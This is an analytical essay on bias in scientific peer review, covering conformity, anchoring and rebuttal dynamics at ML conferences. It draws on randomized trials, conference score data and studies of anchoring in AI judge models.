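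Gao and colleagues concluded that conformity was the main bias in ACL's reviewing. They cite Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which people went along with a group that was plainly wrong, and a 2011 study by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people estimated factual quantities. Those who saw others' answers made more similar estimates and grew more confident, although the consensus was often less accurate than the average of independent answers.

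But reviewers would also converge if they were being reasonable. Suppose each score is the paper's true quality plus an error, and that the errors are independent and equally large on average. Four reviewers give a paper 3, 5, 6 and 6. The reviewer who gave the 3 has no reason to trust that score more than the other three. The best estimate is the average of all four, 5, which has half the typical error of a single score. This reviewer should therefore move up two points even without reading the rebuttal.

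Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, derive the general rule for two estimates. Let $v_x$ be the error variance of a reviewer's own score, $v_y$ that of a colleague's, and $c$ the covariance between their errors. The reviewer's own score should get the weight

$$a=\frac{v_y-c}{v_x+v_y-2c},$$

and the colleague's score should get the rest. If the two are equally reliable, each gets a half, however strongly their errors are correlated. A reviewer should ignore the colleague completely only when $v_x=c$, for instance if the colleague's score contains the reviewer's own error and some further noise on top.

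Convergence alone therefore isn't evidence of bias. Reviewers would be conforming if they moved further than this rule allows, or if they gave weight to colleagues for reasons unrelated to those colleagues' accuracy. One of Gao and colleagues' results bears on the second possibility. A rational reviewer should move further towards colleagues who know the subject better, but the reviewers' confidence ratings did not significantly predict who moved. Reviewers may have ignored useful information, or they may have learned that a colleague's stated confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

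Even when averaging is rational, it helps the individual reviewers more than the panel. Suppose each reviewer moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from an initial score $x_i$ to the panel's average $\bar x$, so that the new score is $(1-\lambda)x_i+\lambda\bar x$. The scores move closer together, but their average is still $\bar x$, so an area chair who averages them gets the same number as before.

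The effect on accuracy follows from an identity. If the paper deserves a score of $q$, the average squared error of $n$ reviewers is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-q)^2=(\bar x-q)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2.$$

Averaging shrinks the second term, the reviewers' disagreement, but not the first, which includes any error they share. Suppose the paper deserves a 3 because its test data had leaked into the training data, and only the harshest reviewer noticed. The average squared error starts at 5.5 and falls to 4 if everyone moves to 5, so the reviewers become more accurate on average. But the panel's verdict is as wrong as before, and the reviewer who was right is now two points off.

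If that reviewer instead tells the others about the leak and they check it, all four should end up at 3. Here the reviewers exchange reasons as well as scores, and the average moves. Gao and colleagues propose hiding each review from the other reviewers, so that each reviewer responds only to the authors and the area chair combines the independent opinions. The area chair would still see the disagreement, but reviewers could no longer correct one another's factual mistakes.

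### Rises and falls across conferences

If reviewers mainly followed one another, generous reviewers should lower their scores about as often as harsh reviewers raise theirs. That fits the data from ACL 2018 but not from ICLR.

| | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Rises per fall | Change in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 (scale of 1 to 6) | 245 | 248 | 1 | 0.00 |
| ICLR 2024 (scale of 1 to 10) | 4,666 | 359 | 13 | +0.28 |
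| ICLR 2025 (scale of 1 to 10) | 10,728 | 640 | 17 | +0.37 |

CHI 2020 falls in between, with about four papers rising by half a point or more for every one that fell as far.

Going by the averages that Kargaran and colleagues report, reviewers at ICLR 2025 added about 18,200 points in total and took away about 1,200. Reviewers who meet in the middle take away as many points as they add. Even if every lowered score came from such a compromise, compromise could account for only 6 or 7% of the upward movement. The rest must come from something that pushes scores in one direction, such as the authors' arguments, the revised papers, or reviewers who had started low on purpose. It could also come from one-sided conformity, in which harsh reviewers give way to generous ones but not the reverse.

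The even split between rising and falling scores at ACL doesn't show that reviewers there were moving toward each paper's average score, either. If they had been, many papers would have had one reviewer raise their score and another lower theirs. At least one score rose on 227 papers and at least one fell on 221, but only 29 papers had both, compared with about 33 expected if rises and falls were independent.

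Usually one reviewer changed their score and the others did not. In the example, if the reviewer who gave a 3 moves to 5 and nobody else changes, the average rises from 5 to 5.5, which helps the paper. If every reviewer had moved to the average, it would have stayed at 5. Over a whole conference these shifts can cancel out, since some of the reviewers who move start above the others and lower the average, but they can still determine whether an individual paper is accepted.

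### Who speaks first at ICML 2020

Experiments that vary who influences whom can help show whether reviewers influence one another. Few researchers have been able to run them in real peer review, and Boudreau, who surveys the published randomized experiments in a chapter revised in January 2026, describes causal research on the subject as limited. In one of the largest such experiments, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested at ICML 2020 whether the first reviewer to speak in a discussion sways the others.

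They had some reason to expect this. In earlier laboratory studies, the first solution proposed to a group predicted the group's decision better than the members' initial opinions did. But in some of those studies people chose whether to speak first, and people who choose to may be more forceful in general. To measure the effect of going first, the researchers had to choose at random who did.

The experiment covered 1,544 papers with middling average scores, each with at least one reviewer leaning towards acceptance and one towards rejection. For 755 of the papers, the program chairs emailed the most positive reviewer to ask for an opening comment, and later asked the most negative reviewer to contribute. For the other 789, they reversed the order. The second request kept the mix of reviewers in the discussion similar across both groups, so that only the order differed. Nobody told the reviewers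 or area chairs about the experiment.

Many reviewers did as they were asked. The most positive reviewer opened 53% of the discussions in the first group and 9% in the second, while the most negative reviewer opened 15% in the first and 59% in the second. As a result, the openers' average initial score was 1.27 points higher in the first group than in the second (4.03 versus 2.76 on a six-point scale).

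| | Most positive reviewer asked to open | Most negative reviewer asked to open |
|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 21% | 25% |
| Change in the opener's score | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Change in the average score | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Change in the spread (standard deviation) | −0.23 | −0.21 |

Which reviewer spoke first made no clear difference to the outcome. If anything, papers did slightly better when a critic went first, the opposite of what herding would produce. In the 2020 version, the difference in acceptance had a p-value of .122, so if the order had no effect, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in eight. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) used a different test in the published version and got .104.

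The difference was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 8 percentage points lower acceptance with a positive opener to 1 point higher. Only some of the reviewers complied, so actually going first could have around twice the effect of being asked to. Even so, an enthusiastic opening probably didn't improve a paper's chances by more than two or three points.

This rules out a large effect of speaking first, but it is little evidence about conformity in general. When the discussion began, reviewers could already read everyone's reviews and the authors' reply. Reviewers who gave way on seeing that the other scores were all higher would have done so equally in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal it. Stelmakh and colleagues found that scores converged in both groups, with the spread falling by about a fifth from an initial 1.1. The experiment also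 didn't vary how senior or confident the first speaker was, or what the area chair said.

Reviewers may also respond to how the opener's opinion is changing. Critics who opened the discussion tended to soften, and Stelmakh and colleagues note that this might have encouraged others to be kinder. That would fit the slightly higher acceptance rate when critics went first. In a stricter analysis of 937 papers with wider disagreements, the rates were 21% and 26%, with a p-value of .079. This is weak evidence at most, and the researchers don't claim it as a finding.

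In the trial, positive openers started about half a point above the average score of all reviewers and came down by 0.10. Negative openers started about three quarters of a point below it and came up by 0.20. Both closed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the gap. Under the simple averaging model, they would have closed all of it, so by that standard they moved too little, if anything.

They may have had good reasons. A reviewer knows the grounds for their own score better than the grounds for anyone else's, and a score partly reflects taste, which a colleague's opinion shouldn't necessarily change.

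### Responses to invented scores

The experiment with fictitious scores that Liu and colleagues mention came closer to isolating the effect of other people's scores, because its reviewers saw no rebuttal and had no discussion. Teplitskiy and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation in medical research. After scoring a proposal from 1 to 8, most reviewers saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", that supposedly came from other reviewers. The researchers had invented these ranges and set them entirely above or below the reviewer's own score.

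Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these cases, all but once towards the invented scores. In 30 control reviews, where reviewers saw only their own score again and could also change it, none did. Everyone was anonymous, so reviewers had no colleagues to please or be embarrassed in front of, and most were probably treating the scores they were shown as information.

The reviewers gave the other scores little weight, though. More than half didn't change their own score at all, and most of the changes were of a single point. On average they moved about half a point towards ranges whose midpoint was 2.75 points away, which is again about a fifth of the way. Under the formula, they should move halfway if the two estimates are equally reliable. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that experts, like novices, give too little weight to other people's opinions.

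A better sign of irrationality is that some reviewers changed their scores much more readily than others without being less accurate. The most cited tenth of reviewers were about 26 percentage points less likely to change a score than the less cited half. Women were about 13 points more likely to change a score than men, and the difference was larger on proposals reviewed mostly by men. Yet neither citations nor gender predicted how far a reviewer's initial score was from the average of the other real reviewers' scores, which the researchers used as a stand-in for quality.

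Under the averaging rule, only accuracy should determine how much weight people give themselves. When the most prominent reviewers keep their opinions and others move towards them, the result leans towards those opinions whether or not they are better. The study had no outside measure of a proposal's merit, so it can't show how much this reduced accuracy.

Reviewers who had given one of the two lowest scores raised their scores only 24% of the time, while those who had given one of the two highest lowered theirs 64% of the time. Reviewers in the middle of the scale, for whom the researchers chose the direction at random, were about equally willing to go up or down. The difference at the extremes might therefore come from the kind of reviewer who gives extreme scores, or the kind of proposal that receives them.

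At ICLR and ICML, by contrast, harsh reviewers changed their scores at least as readily as generous ones. One of the many differences between the settings is that at ICLR and ICML an author had answered the harsh reviewers' objections. This is indirect evidence that rebuttals cause some of the score changes that might otherwise be attributed to the influence of other reviewers' scores.

### Agreement within a panel and between panels

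At ICLR, the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper fell from 1.46 to 1.31 points in 2024 and from 1.46 to 1.33 in 2025, a 9 to 10% drop in disagreement. Kargaran and colleagues treat this drop as a measure of the reviewers' influence on one another, but they acknowledge that they had no control group of reviewers who couldn't see the other reviews. A rebuttal that satisfied the one unhappy reviewer would also narrow the gap.

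In 2025, disagreement among reviewers fell by 48% for papers that ICLR chose for oral presentations and by 6% for papers it rejected. Kargaran and colleagues suggest that reviewers influence one another more on strong papers. But ICLR chose the oral papers after the final scores were in, and it would favor papers whose reviewers had all become enthusiastic, so some of the difference would appear even if reviewers influenced one another equally on all papers.

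A better test of whether agreement means accuracy is to have separate groups discuss the same case. If discussion helps each group find the right answer, the groups should also come to agree with one another. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) that did this with hospital records. Thirteen physicians judged the care of patients who had serious complications, first alone and then after discussing the case with a partner. The table shows reliability, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

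| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Did medical care cause the problem? Same pair | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Did medical care cause the problem? Different pairs | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| How good was the care overall? Same pair | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| How good was the care overall? Different pairs | 0.14 | 0.17 |

After talking, partners agreed with each other much more, but their agreement with physicians in other pairs barely rose. Anyone who saw only one pair would have greatly overestimated how reliable its conclusion was.

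Plain averaging would produce almost the same numbers, so they don't prove conformity. Suppose each physician's rating contains some error of their own and some that they share with their partner, and that in discussion each moves part of the way towards the other. If they move far enough to raise agreement within pairs from 0.46 to 0.71, agreement between pairs should rise from 0.36 to about 0.42. The physicians reached 0.40. For the overall quality of care, the same calculation predicts 0.16, and they reached 0.17. These figures give no sign that the better argument tended to win, since the physicians could have reached about the same agreement by exchanging ratings without any discussion.

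Stelmakh and colleagues report that in several other studies of medical and grant reviewing, agreement between groups also failed to improve and often got worse. Averaging independent errors shouldn't make it worse, so some of those groups must have drifted in their own directions, perhaps following a persuasive member or a local idea of what a good score means. The same could happen to judges who discuss an AI debate before voting, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they had chosen the right side.

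## A randomised test of whether reviewers stick to their first score

Three quarters of the scores at ICLR 2025 stayed the same after the rebuttals, and Kargaran and colleagues found that a reviewer's initial score predicted score changes better than anything in the rebuttal. Both findings are consistent with anchoring, but also with reviewers reading every rebuttal carefully and responding as they should.

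Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 5 because the idea seems dull and the authors didn't compare their method with its main rival. The authors then run the comparison and their method wins, but the reviewer keeps the 5. If the dull idea alone was enough for a 5, the reviewer is right not to change the score. But if the reviewer would have given the paper a 6 had it included the comparison from the start, the first score is making the second one too low.

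### Seeing the correction late or from the start

Liu and colleagues designed their trial to test that second possibility. They compared reviewers who saw a correction late with a control group that saw it from the start. This comparison is valid only if the groups don't differ in any other way.

In a real conference, a lot else differs. Authors write each rebuttal to answer particular reviews, so rebuttals vary in strength, and a reviewer who hasn't written a review has given the authors nothing to answer. Some reviewers may also hold a mistake against authors who have since fixed it.

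The researchers therefore invented a paper about a tool that flags untrustworthy products on shopping websites. They recruited 108 people from US universities. All had a recent computer science publication, and 101 were PhD students. Each person reviewed the paper during a 30-minute video call. The main result appeared only in an animated chart, which showed a rating climb from a baseline of 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The 54 people in the control group saw the animation, while the other 54 saw a single frozen frame in which the rating reached only 2.23. The surrounding text gave no figures, so it fitted both versions.

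Participants thought the study was about new kinds of media in papers, and the review form asked them to comment on any animated figures or write "N/A". When someone in the frozen-chart group submitted a review, the experimenter secretly switched the web page to the working animation, acted confused by the "N/A", and suggested reloading the page. The participant then saw the strong result and could edit any part of the review.

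The fault seemed to lie with the browser, so reviewers had no reason to mark the authors down for it. They all received the same correction, whatever they had criticized, and then saw exactly the same paper as the control group. Anyone who worked out the study's real purpose would have been excluded, but nobody did.

### Most of the gap closed, though few reviewers moved

Reviewers gave an overall score from 1 to 10 and several category scores from 1 to 4. The category most relevant to the chart was "evaluation", which covers how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

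| Mean score | Frozen chart, initial | Frozen chart, revised | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

If $\bar I$, $\bar R$ and $\bar C$ are the mean initial, revised and control scores, the share of the gap that the reviewers closed is

$$\frac{\bar R-\bar I}{\bar C-\bar I}.$$

For the overall score this is 0.39 out of 0.52, or 75%. For the evaluation score it is 108%, so the reviewers ended up very slightly above the control group.

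Only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score. Nine raised it by one point and six by two, for a total of 21 points. The group had started 28 points behind the control group in total, so these 15 reviewers closed three quarters of the gap.

That 28% of reviewers is not much more than the 23% of ICLR 2025 scores that rose. The correction in this experiment was real, concerned the paper's main result, and reached every reviewer. Most overall scores didn't change, yet the average came close to where it should have been. The correction was worth only about half a point on average, and reviewers could give only whole points. So a conference where most scores stay the same doesn't necessarily have an anchoring problem.

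The correction may have had so little effect because participants found the result hard to interpret. Some said they had no context for judging whether the weak result mattered, and they remained unsure about the strong one. Eleven participants changed a category score but not the overall score.

A group average can also hide errors in opposite directions. The 15 who changed their scores raised them by 1.4 points on average, but some may have gone too far while others stayed too low. They were also on a call with an experimenter who had just pointed out a fault and asked them to edit their reviews. Some may have felt expected to raise their scores, which would have made anchoring harder to detect.

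### How much anchoring the trial could have missed

To test for anchoring, Liu and colleagues took every possible pair of one control score and one revised score and counted how often the control score was higher, with ties counting as half. The resulting effect size is

$$A=P(C>R)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(C=R).$$

If the two groups score alike, $A$ is 0.5, and anchoring would raise it. $A$ was 0.50 for the overall score (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.61) and 0.49 for the evaluation score (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.59). Neither result is evidence of anchoring.

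But the interval for the overall score is too wide to be strong evidence against anchoring. Before the correction, when the two groups had seen different charts, $A$ was only 0.59, which lies inside the interval. If all 54 reviewers had kept their original overall scores, the test would have given a p-value of 0.058, which is still not significant at the usual 5% level.

The evaluation scores are more informative because the frozen chart had a clearer effect on them, with an initial $A$ of 0.64 and a p-value of 0.0096. The test would therefore have detected it if reviewers had stuck completely to their first scores. But going by the top of the revised interval, roughly two thirds of the original difference could have remained.

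The trial was less sensitive than planned because the reviewers disagreed more than expected. The appendix to the preprint by Liu and colleagues explains that they aimed for at least 100 participants in order to detect a gap of 0.25 points. They based this on ICLR 2022, where the scores for a single paper had an average variance of 1.53. In the trial the variances were 2.53 for the revised scores and 2.00 for the control scores, which gives the gap between the two means a standard error of

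$$\sqrt{\frac{2.53+2.00}{54}}\approx 0.29.$$

The measured remaining gap was 0.13 points, but the true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from −0.44 to 0.70. By the standard formula, the smallest gap the trial had an 80% chance of detecting was about 0.7 points, which is larger than the gap the frozen chart initially created. To detect a remaining gap half the size of the initial one, the researchers would have needed more than 400 people in each group.

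They also departed from their registered plan, which was to compare only the mean overall scores. They switched to $A$ because the steps on a review scale aren't necessarily equal, and they added the evaluation score because the chart was meant to affect it. Changes like these can let researchers choose whichever test suits them, but that doesn't seem to have happened here. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in the Conference Rebuttal Process* (Liu, 2023), the first author's master's thesis, reports the originally planned test, which gave a p-value of 0.35 and leads to the same conclusion.

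There is one tentative sign of anchoring, among reviewers who rated their own confidence at 1 or 2 out of 5. Each group had 13 of them, and their revised scores averaged 5.62 in the experimental group and 6.15 in the control group. The 41 more confident reviewers in each group averaged 6.00, so all of the remaining seven-point shortfall in the experimental group's total score came from the less confident reviewers.

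With groups of 13, a few generous people among the controls could produce the same difference, and the interval for $A$ runs from 0.42 to 0.83. This was also one of several exploratory comparisons. It is plausible that people who are unsure of their judgment would lean on a number they have already written down. At ICLR, however, the more confident reviewers were, if anything, less likely to raise their scores, although they may have had better reasons for keeping them.

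### A correction that nobody disputed

In the trial, reviewers could see the new information for themselves. Nobody argued for it, and they had no reason to doubt it. Rebuttals rarely contain information like that. If the authors reply that a comparison would be unfair because the rival method uses more data, the reviewer has to decide whether that is true and whether it matters, knowing that the authors want a higher score. A reviewer who keeps the original score may have good reason to distrust the reply.

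The trial also tested only one kind of correction, a true one that favored the paper. It therefore gives evidence about $c$ in the earlier formula, the share of wrong judgments that get fixed, under nearly ideal conditions. No group received a misleading correction, so the trial doesn't measure $m$, the share of right judgments that an advocate spoils, and reviewers who believed everything they heard would have passed easily.

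Liu and colleagues deliberately left out the social side of reviewing. At a conference, colleagues and area chairs can see the first review, and a reviewer may defend it to avoid looking careless. Reviewers in the trial also had only minutes to become attached to their scores, whereas at ICML 2026, 12 days passed between the review deadline and the start of the discussion. By then a reviewer may have forgotten the paper's details and have little to rely on except the old review, although a half-forgotten opinion may also be easier to give up.

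With those limits, the trial makes it somewhat less likely that attachment to a first score is the main reason scores don't change. When the evidence was plain, enough reviewers used it to bring the average score most of the way to the control group's. If reviewers respond less to real rebuttals, the cause may be doubt about the authors' claims, the effort of checking them, or the presence of an audience, all of which the trial lacked. For debate, where judges often start with beliefs of their own, this suggests that a debater has a better chance of overcoming a wrong first impression by pointing to something the judge can check directly than by argument alone.

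### Later evidence from random numbers

No direct replication of the trial seems to have been published. The closest later study of human judges is a survey reported in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (Bornmann and Ganser, 2025). It adapts Tversky and Kahneman's classic anchoring experiment, in which they spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. People then estimated the percentage, and the median estimate was 25% for those who saw a 10 and 45% for those who saw a 65.

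Bornmann and Ganser asked 12,041 researchers to rate papers they had cited, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some of them received a random "access code" between 1 and 99 and first had to say whether the paper deserved a higher or lower number. Their ratings rose by about one point for every 10 points on the code, or by 0.7 points if Bornmann and Ganser had told them what the code was for. Knowing the paper well did not clearly reduce the effect. The code had no effect in an earlier version of the survey, where people only typed it in without comparing it to anything.

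Researchers therefore do anchor when they judge papers, at least among the 3% of those invited who answered. But any pull from a random code is a bias, because the code deserves no weight, whereas a reviewer's first score comes from reading the paper and deserves considerable weight. If a first score exerted the same unjustified pull as the code, about a tenth of the distance, the reviewers in the trial would have ended up only 0.05 points short. Detecting that would take around 10,000 reviewers in each group.

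### Tests on AI reviewers

Researchers can easily get a control group when they study AI models, because the same model can judge the same text again with no memory of the first time. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they added a note that the text was a revision, along with a supposed previous score that they had picked at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the note, with drops ranging from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet.

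This may not be anchoring in the strict sense. In closer tests on a few of the models, adding the note had a marked effect, but changing the number in it had comparatively little. The models may have inferred that a text that had failed before was probably weak, which would be reasonable, since nobody had told them the score was random. Still, this led to mistakes when the note was wrong. In a classification task with answers from human labelers, notes of this kind prevented 48% of error corrections and changed 10% of correct judgments to the wrong label that the note suggested.

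Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, found a weaker pull in a setting closer to peer review. They had three open-weight models assess 98 health research papers on a four-point scale and suggested each of the four possible scores in turn. The models gave the suggested score 32% of the time, modestly above the 25% expected if they had ignored the suggestions.

An AI model may also become anchored to its own earlier judgments. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a model that rated the importance of many review comments on the same paper within one conversation. When several reviewers raised similar concerns, the model rated them all significant, with nearly identical reasoning, though experts had rated them marginal. This observation did not come from a controlled comparison, so the model may have made the same mistake three times independently.

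He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a way to detect entrenched beliefs without a control group. If a judge gives a paper a probability $b$ of deserving acceptance, that number should already reflect everything the judge knows. New evidence may raise or lower it, but the average change $\Delta b$ should be zero whatever the starting point:

$$E[\Delta b \mid b]=0.$$

A judge is drifting towards its existing opinion regardless of the evidence if its beliefs tend to rise when they start high and fall when they start low. He et al. asked six AI models to act as area chairs for ICLR papers, using the abstracts, reviews and rebuttals. The models usually drifted when they reasoned step by step. On forecasting questions, more drift was associated with less accurate answers. The researchers didn't find this link for the ICLR papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions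 are a noisy standard for accuracy.

The method detects a different fault from the one Liu and colleagues looked for. Suppose a judge starts at 60%, and the evidence should move this to 80% or 40% with equal probability. An anchored judge moves only half as far, to 70% or 50%. The average is still 60%, so the judge passes the test despite underreacting every time. To detect this underreaction, researchers still need to know what probability a judge who saw all the evidence from the start would have given.

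## Who replies to a rebuttal and which points get answered

In Liu and colleagues' trial, every reviewer saw the correction. At a real conference, some reviewers never return to a paper after reviewing it, those who do may differ from the rest, and reviewers and authors both choose which points to discuss. Any of these can distort the outcome, even if everyone who takes part reasons well.

Suppose a paper deserves a 5, and one reviewer gives it a 3 and another a 7, so the average is correct. The authors reply to the first reviewer, who had misread a proof and now correctly raises the score to 5. Nobody corrects the second reviewer, so the average rises to 6. If instead only the second reviewer had revised their score to 5, after learning of a real flaw from the other review, the average would have fallen to 4. In both cases, correcting one score makes the average wrong by a point.

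It matters which reviewers drop out, as well as how many. If they dropped out at random, errors like these would roughly cancel out over a whole conference, and rebuttals would just have less effect.

### How many reviewers reply

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) covers the conference now called NeurIPS. It reports that reviewers posted in the discussion for 4,180 of 13,674 reviewer-paper pairs (31%). No reviewer posted on 842 of about 2,400 papers, and only one did on another 339. About half the papers therefore had no exchange between reviewers, which makes it less surprising that only a tenth of the scores changed.

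At ICLR, reviewers can reply to the authors directly. Kargaran and colleagues found that reviewers did so for 39.6% of reviews in 2024 and 50.5% in 2025.

| Share of reviews with a message from | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The authors | 80% | 73% |
| The reviewer | 40% | 51% |
| The reviewer, where the score rose | 81% | 87% |
| The reviewer, where the score fell | 51% | 66% |
| The reviewer, where the score stayed the same | 31% | 39% |

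These rates understate how often reviewers replied to rebuttals, because authors posted no rebuttal to about a quarter of the 2025 reviews. Assuming reviewers replied only where there was a rebuttal, they answered about 50% of rebuttals in 2024 and 69% in 2025.

A reviewer who doesn't reply may still have read the rebuttal. About 1,400 of the score increases in 2025 came from reviewers who posted no message, and some of them presumably raised their scores after reading it.

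### Why replies go with higher scores

Getting more reviewers to reply would not necessarily raise authors' scores, despite the gap between 87% and 39%. In the same 2025 counts, 58% of the reviewers who replied left their score unchanged. About 40% raised it, compared with 6% of those who did not reply.

Some of the gap exists because authors had written to 96% of the reviewers who raised their scores but only 66% of those who didn't change them. Among reviews where the authors wrote, the reply rates are about 91% and 59%, again assuming that reviewers never wrote first. The gap is still large, but a third smaller than before.

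More of the link between replies and higher scores may come from reviewers deciding first and replying afterwards. A reviewer who has decided to raise a score can politely say so in one line. One who remains unconvinced has to write an argument or say nothing, and saying nothing is quicker. Reviewers who lowered their scores also replied more often than those who kept them, which fits the idea that a change of mind can lead to a reply, as well as a reply to a change of mind. A good rebuttal could also produce both the reply and the higher score.

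Authors who first wrote to their reviewers between 18 and 24 November 2024 later got a higher score from nearly a third of them. Kargaran and colleagues found that authors who wrote very early, or near or after the original deadline of 26 November, succeeded less often. Late authors may have had weaker cases, or their reviewers may have run out of time, in which case a correct rebuttal would fail for reasons unrelated to its content.

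To measure how replying affects scores, researchers would have to prompt a random selection of reviewers to reply and compare their scores with everyone else's. The ICML 2020 trial can't measure this effect because its organizers sent requests for both groups of papers.

### Which reviewers stay in the discussion

In that trial, which found no clear effect of who spoke first, Stelmakh and colleagues also recorded who took part. The most negative reviewer was active on 87% of the papers in one group and 84% in the other, while the most positive reviewer was active on 79% in both. The organizers had asked both reviewers to take part and sent them reminders, so these rates don't show how often reviewers take part unprompted.

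Papers where only the critic replied must therefore have outnumbered papers where only the supporter did by 5 to 8% of the total. When only the critic replies, the area chair sees the critic respond to the rebuttal and restate any remaining objections. The supporter's case is still on file, but the supporter wrote it before seeing those objections. The area chair might think the supporter has given up, when they may just be busy.

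The imbalance was slight for the average paper. Reviewers who joined the discussion gave initial scores averaging about 3.45 on the six-point scale, compared with 3.52 for all reviewers.

Whether reviewers' silence affects decisions depends on how much area chairs rely on the reviewers who take part. The NIPS 2016 organizers took each paper that had both active and silent reviewers and compared the two groups' average scores. They then checked whether the paper was accepted when the active group's average was higher and rejected when it was lower. Decisions followed this pattern more often than chance would explain ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$), though the effect was small.

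Area chairs may have listened to the active reviewers, or the active reviewers may have been more expert, in which case their scores would have matched the decisions anyway. Invited reviewers did post more than volunteers, and non-students more than students, but these differences were also small. If area chairs do favor active reviewers, and critics are more active, disputed papers are slightly more likely to be rejected. At ICLR, where scores rose strongly overall, any such effect was too weak to matter much.

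### Which criticisms authors answer

A reviewer who does come back sees replies only to the points the authors chose to answer. Suppose a review makes six criticisms, three sound and three mistaken. The authors refute the mistaken ones and don't mention the others. The reviewer checks each reply, correctly finds all three convincing, and raises the score. To avoid this, the reviewer would have to compare the replies with the original review and notice which criticisms went unanswered.

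Even then, a missing reply is hard to interpret. The authors may have had no answer, or they may have reached the length limit.

The main point-by-point studies don't report what share of criticisms authors skip. Kargaran and colleagues labeled each point as answered or not, but they give no overall share. In *RbtAct*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 75,542 criticisms from ICLR 2024 to the passages that answered them and dropped any criticism with no plausible match, so their results describe only how authors handle the points they answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 assigned the labels, which agreed with human labels 89% of the time.

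| Subject of the criticism | Authors had already revised the paper | Authors defended it without changes |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 61% | 16% |
| Writing | 55% | 23% |
| Experiments | 48% | 39% |
| Reproducibility | 46% | 40% |
| Evaluation | 42% | 47% |
| Novelty | 33% | 53% |
| Theory | 33% | 53% |
| All criticisms | 44% | 41% |

Most of the remaining replies promised a revision.

Authors tend to fix what is easy to fix and argue about the rest. That is often reasonable, because a criticism of a proof may simply be wrong, and revision can't fix a lack of novelty. But it means the remaining disputes are mostly about the points reviewers find hardest to judge. A reviewer can easily see whether a figure has been redrawn, but has to follow a defense of a theorem step by step. A reviewer who counts resolved points might credit five small repairs and give too little weight to the one disputed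 assumption the paper depends on.

Wu and colleagues labeled fewer than 2% of the replies as deflections, such as calling a request out of scope. This probably undercounts evasion, since a skillful deflection looks like an answer. For *DISAPERE* (2021), Kennard, O'Gorman and colleagues had computer science graduate students label every sentence in 506 pairs of reviews and rebuttals from ICLR 2019 and 2020. The labels showed that authors often treated a criticism as a question or a request. For example, if a reviewer calls the experiments unconvincing, the authors might run a new one that nobody asked for and report that the task is done. This can be a generous response to a vague complaint, but it also lets the authors choose which experiment to answer it with.

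Open concessions were rare. Authors rejected criticisms in 10.4% of their sentences and conceded them in 2.7%, although arguing takes more words than agreeing. They promised a change or admitted that a criticism was valid in only about 5% of sentences, and said they had made a requested change in about 9%.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes Rebuttal Bench, a set of tasks designed around this problem. Each task provides the reviewers' comments and the authors' reply for one published paper, and the solver has to mark every concern as resolved, partly resolved, not resolved or deflected. In several of the replies, the authors ran a weaker laboratory test than the one the reviewer had asked for. Some excerpts also include a later message in which the reviewer says they are satisfied, but solvers must not treat this as proof that the concern was resolved. A score increase isn't proof either,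 because the reviewer may have accepted the weaker test without noticing the switch.

Letting authors decide which criticisms were valid causes a related problem. *GoodPoint* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) labeled the criticisms of about 19,000 ICLR papers by whether the authors agreed with them and whether they acted or promised to act on them. It then trained a language model to write criticisms that authors accept and act on. This makes sense for a tool that helps authors improve their drafts, but using the labels to measure who was right means trusting people who are defending their own papers. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that authors accept complaints about figures much more readily than complaints about theorems. A reviewer model trained this way might learn to avoid the objections that matter most to the decision.

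Reviewers can be as selective as authors. A reviewer who made six criticisms may reply only about the one that still bothers them, or thank the authors for one new experiment and ignore the rest of the rebuttal. None of these studies measures which points reviewers address in their replies, so authors' selectivity is much better documented than reviewers'.

### Making reviewers respond

*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* recommends forcing every reviewer to change or confirm their scores once the discussion ends. ICML's 2026 rules come close to this by requiring an acknowledgement and a final justification.

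An acknowledgement alone is weak evidence, because a reviewer can give one without reading anything. The written justification requires more from the reviewer and could help an area chair tell someone who kept a score on purpose from someone who forgot about the paper. But a reviewer can satisfy both rules while discussing only one of six points, so the rules do more to address who replies than which points get answered.

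Compulsory replies might also come mostly from reviewers who have nothing to say. ICLR provides weak evidence against this. Between 2024 and 2025, its reply rate rose by 11 percentage points, and the share of replying reviewers who raised their scores rose from 35% to 40%. That share should have fallen if the extra replies had been empty. However, the papers and reviewers were different in the two years, and people who reply under threat of a penalty may also behave differently.

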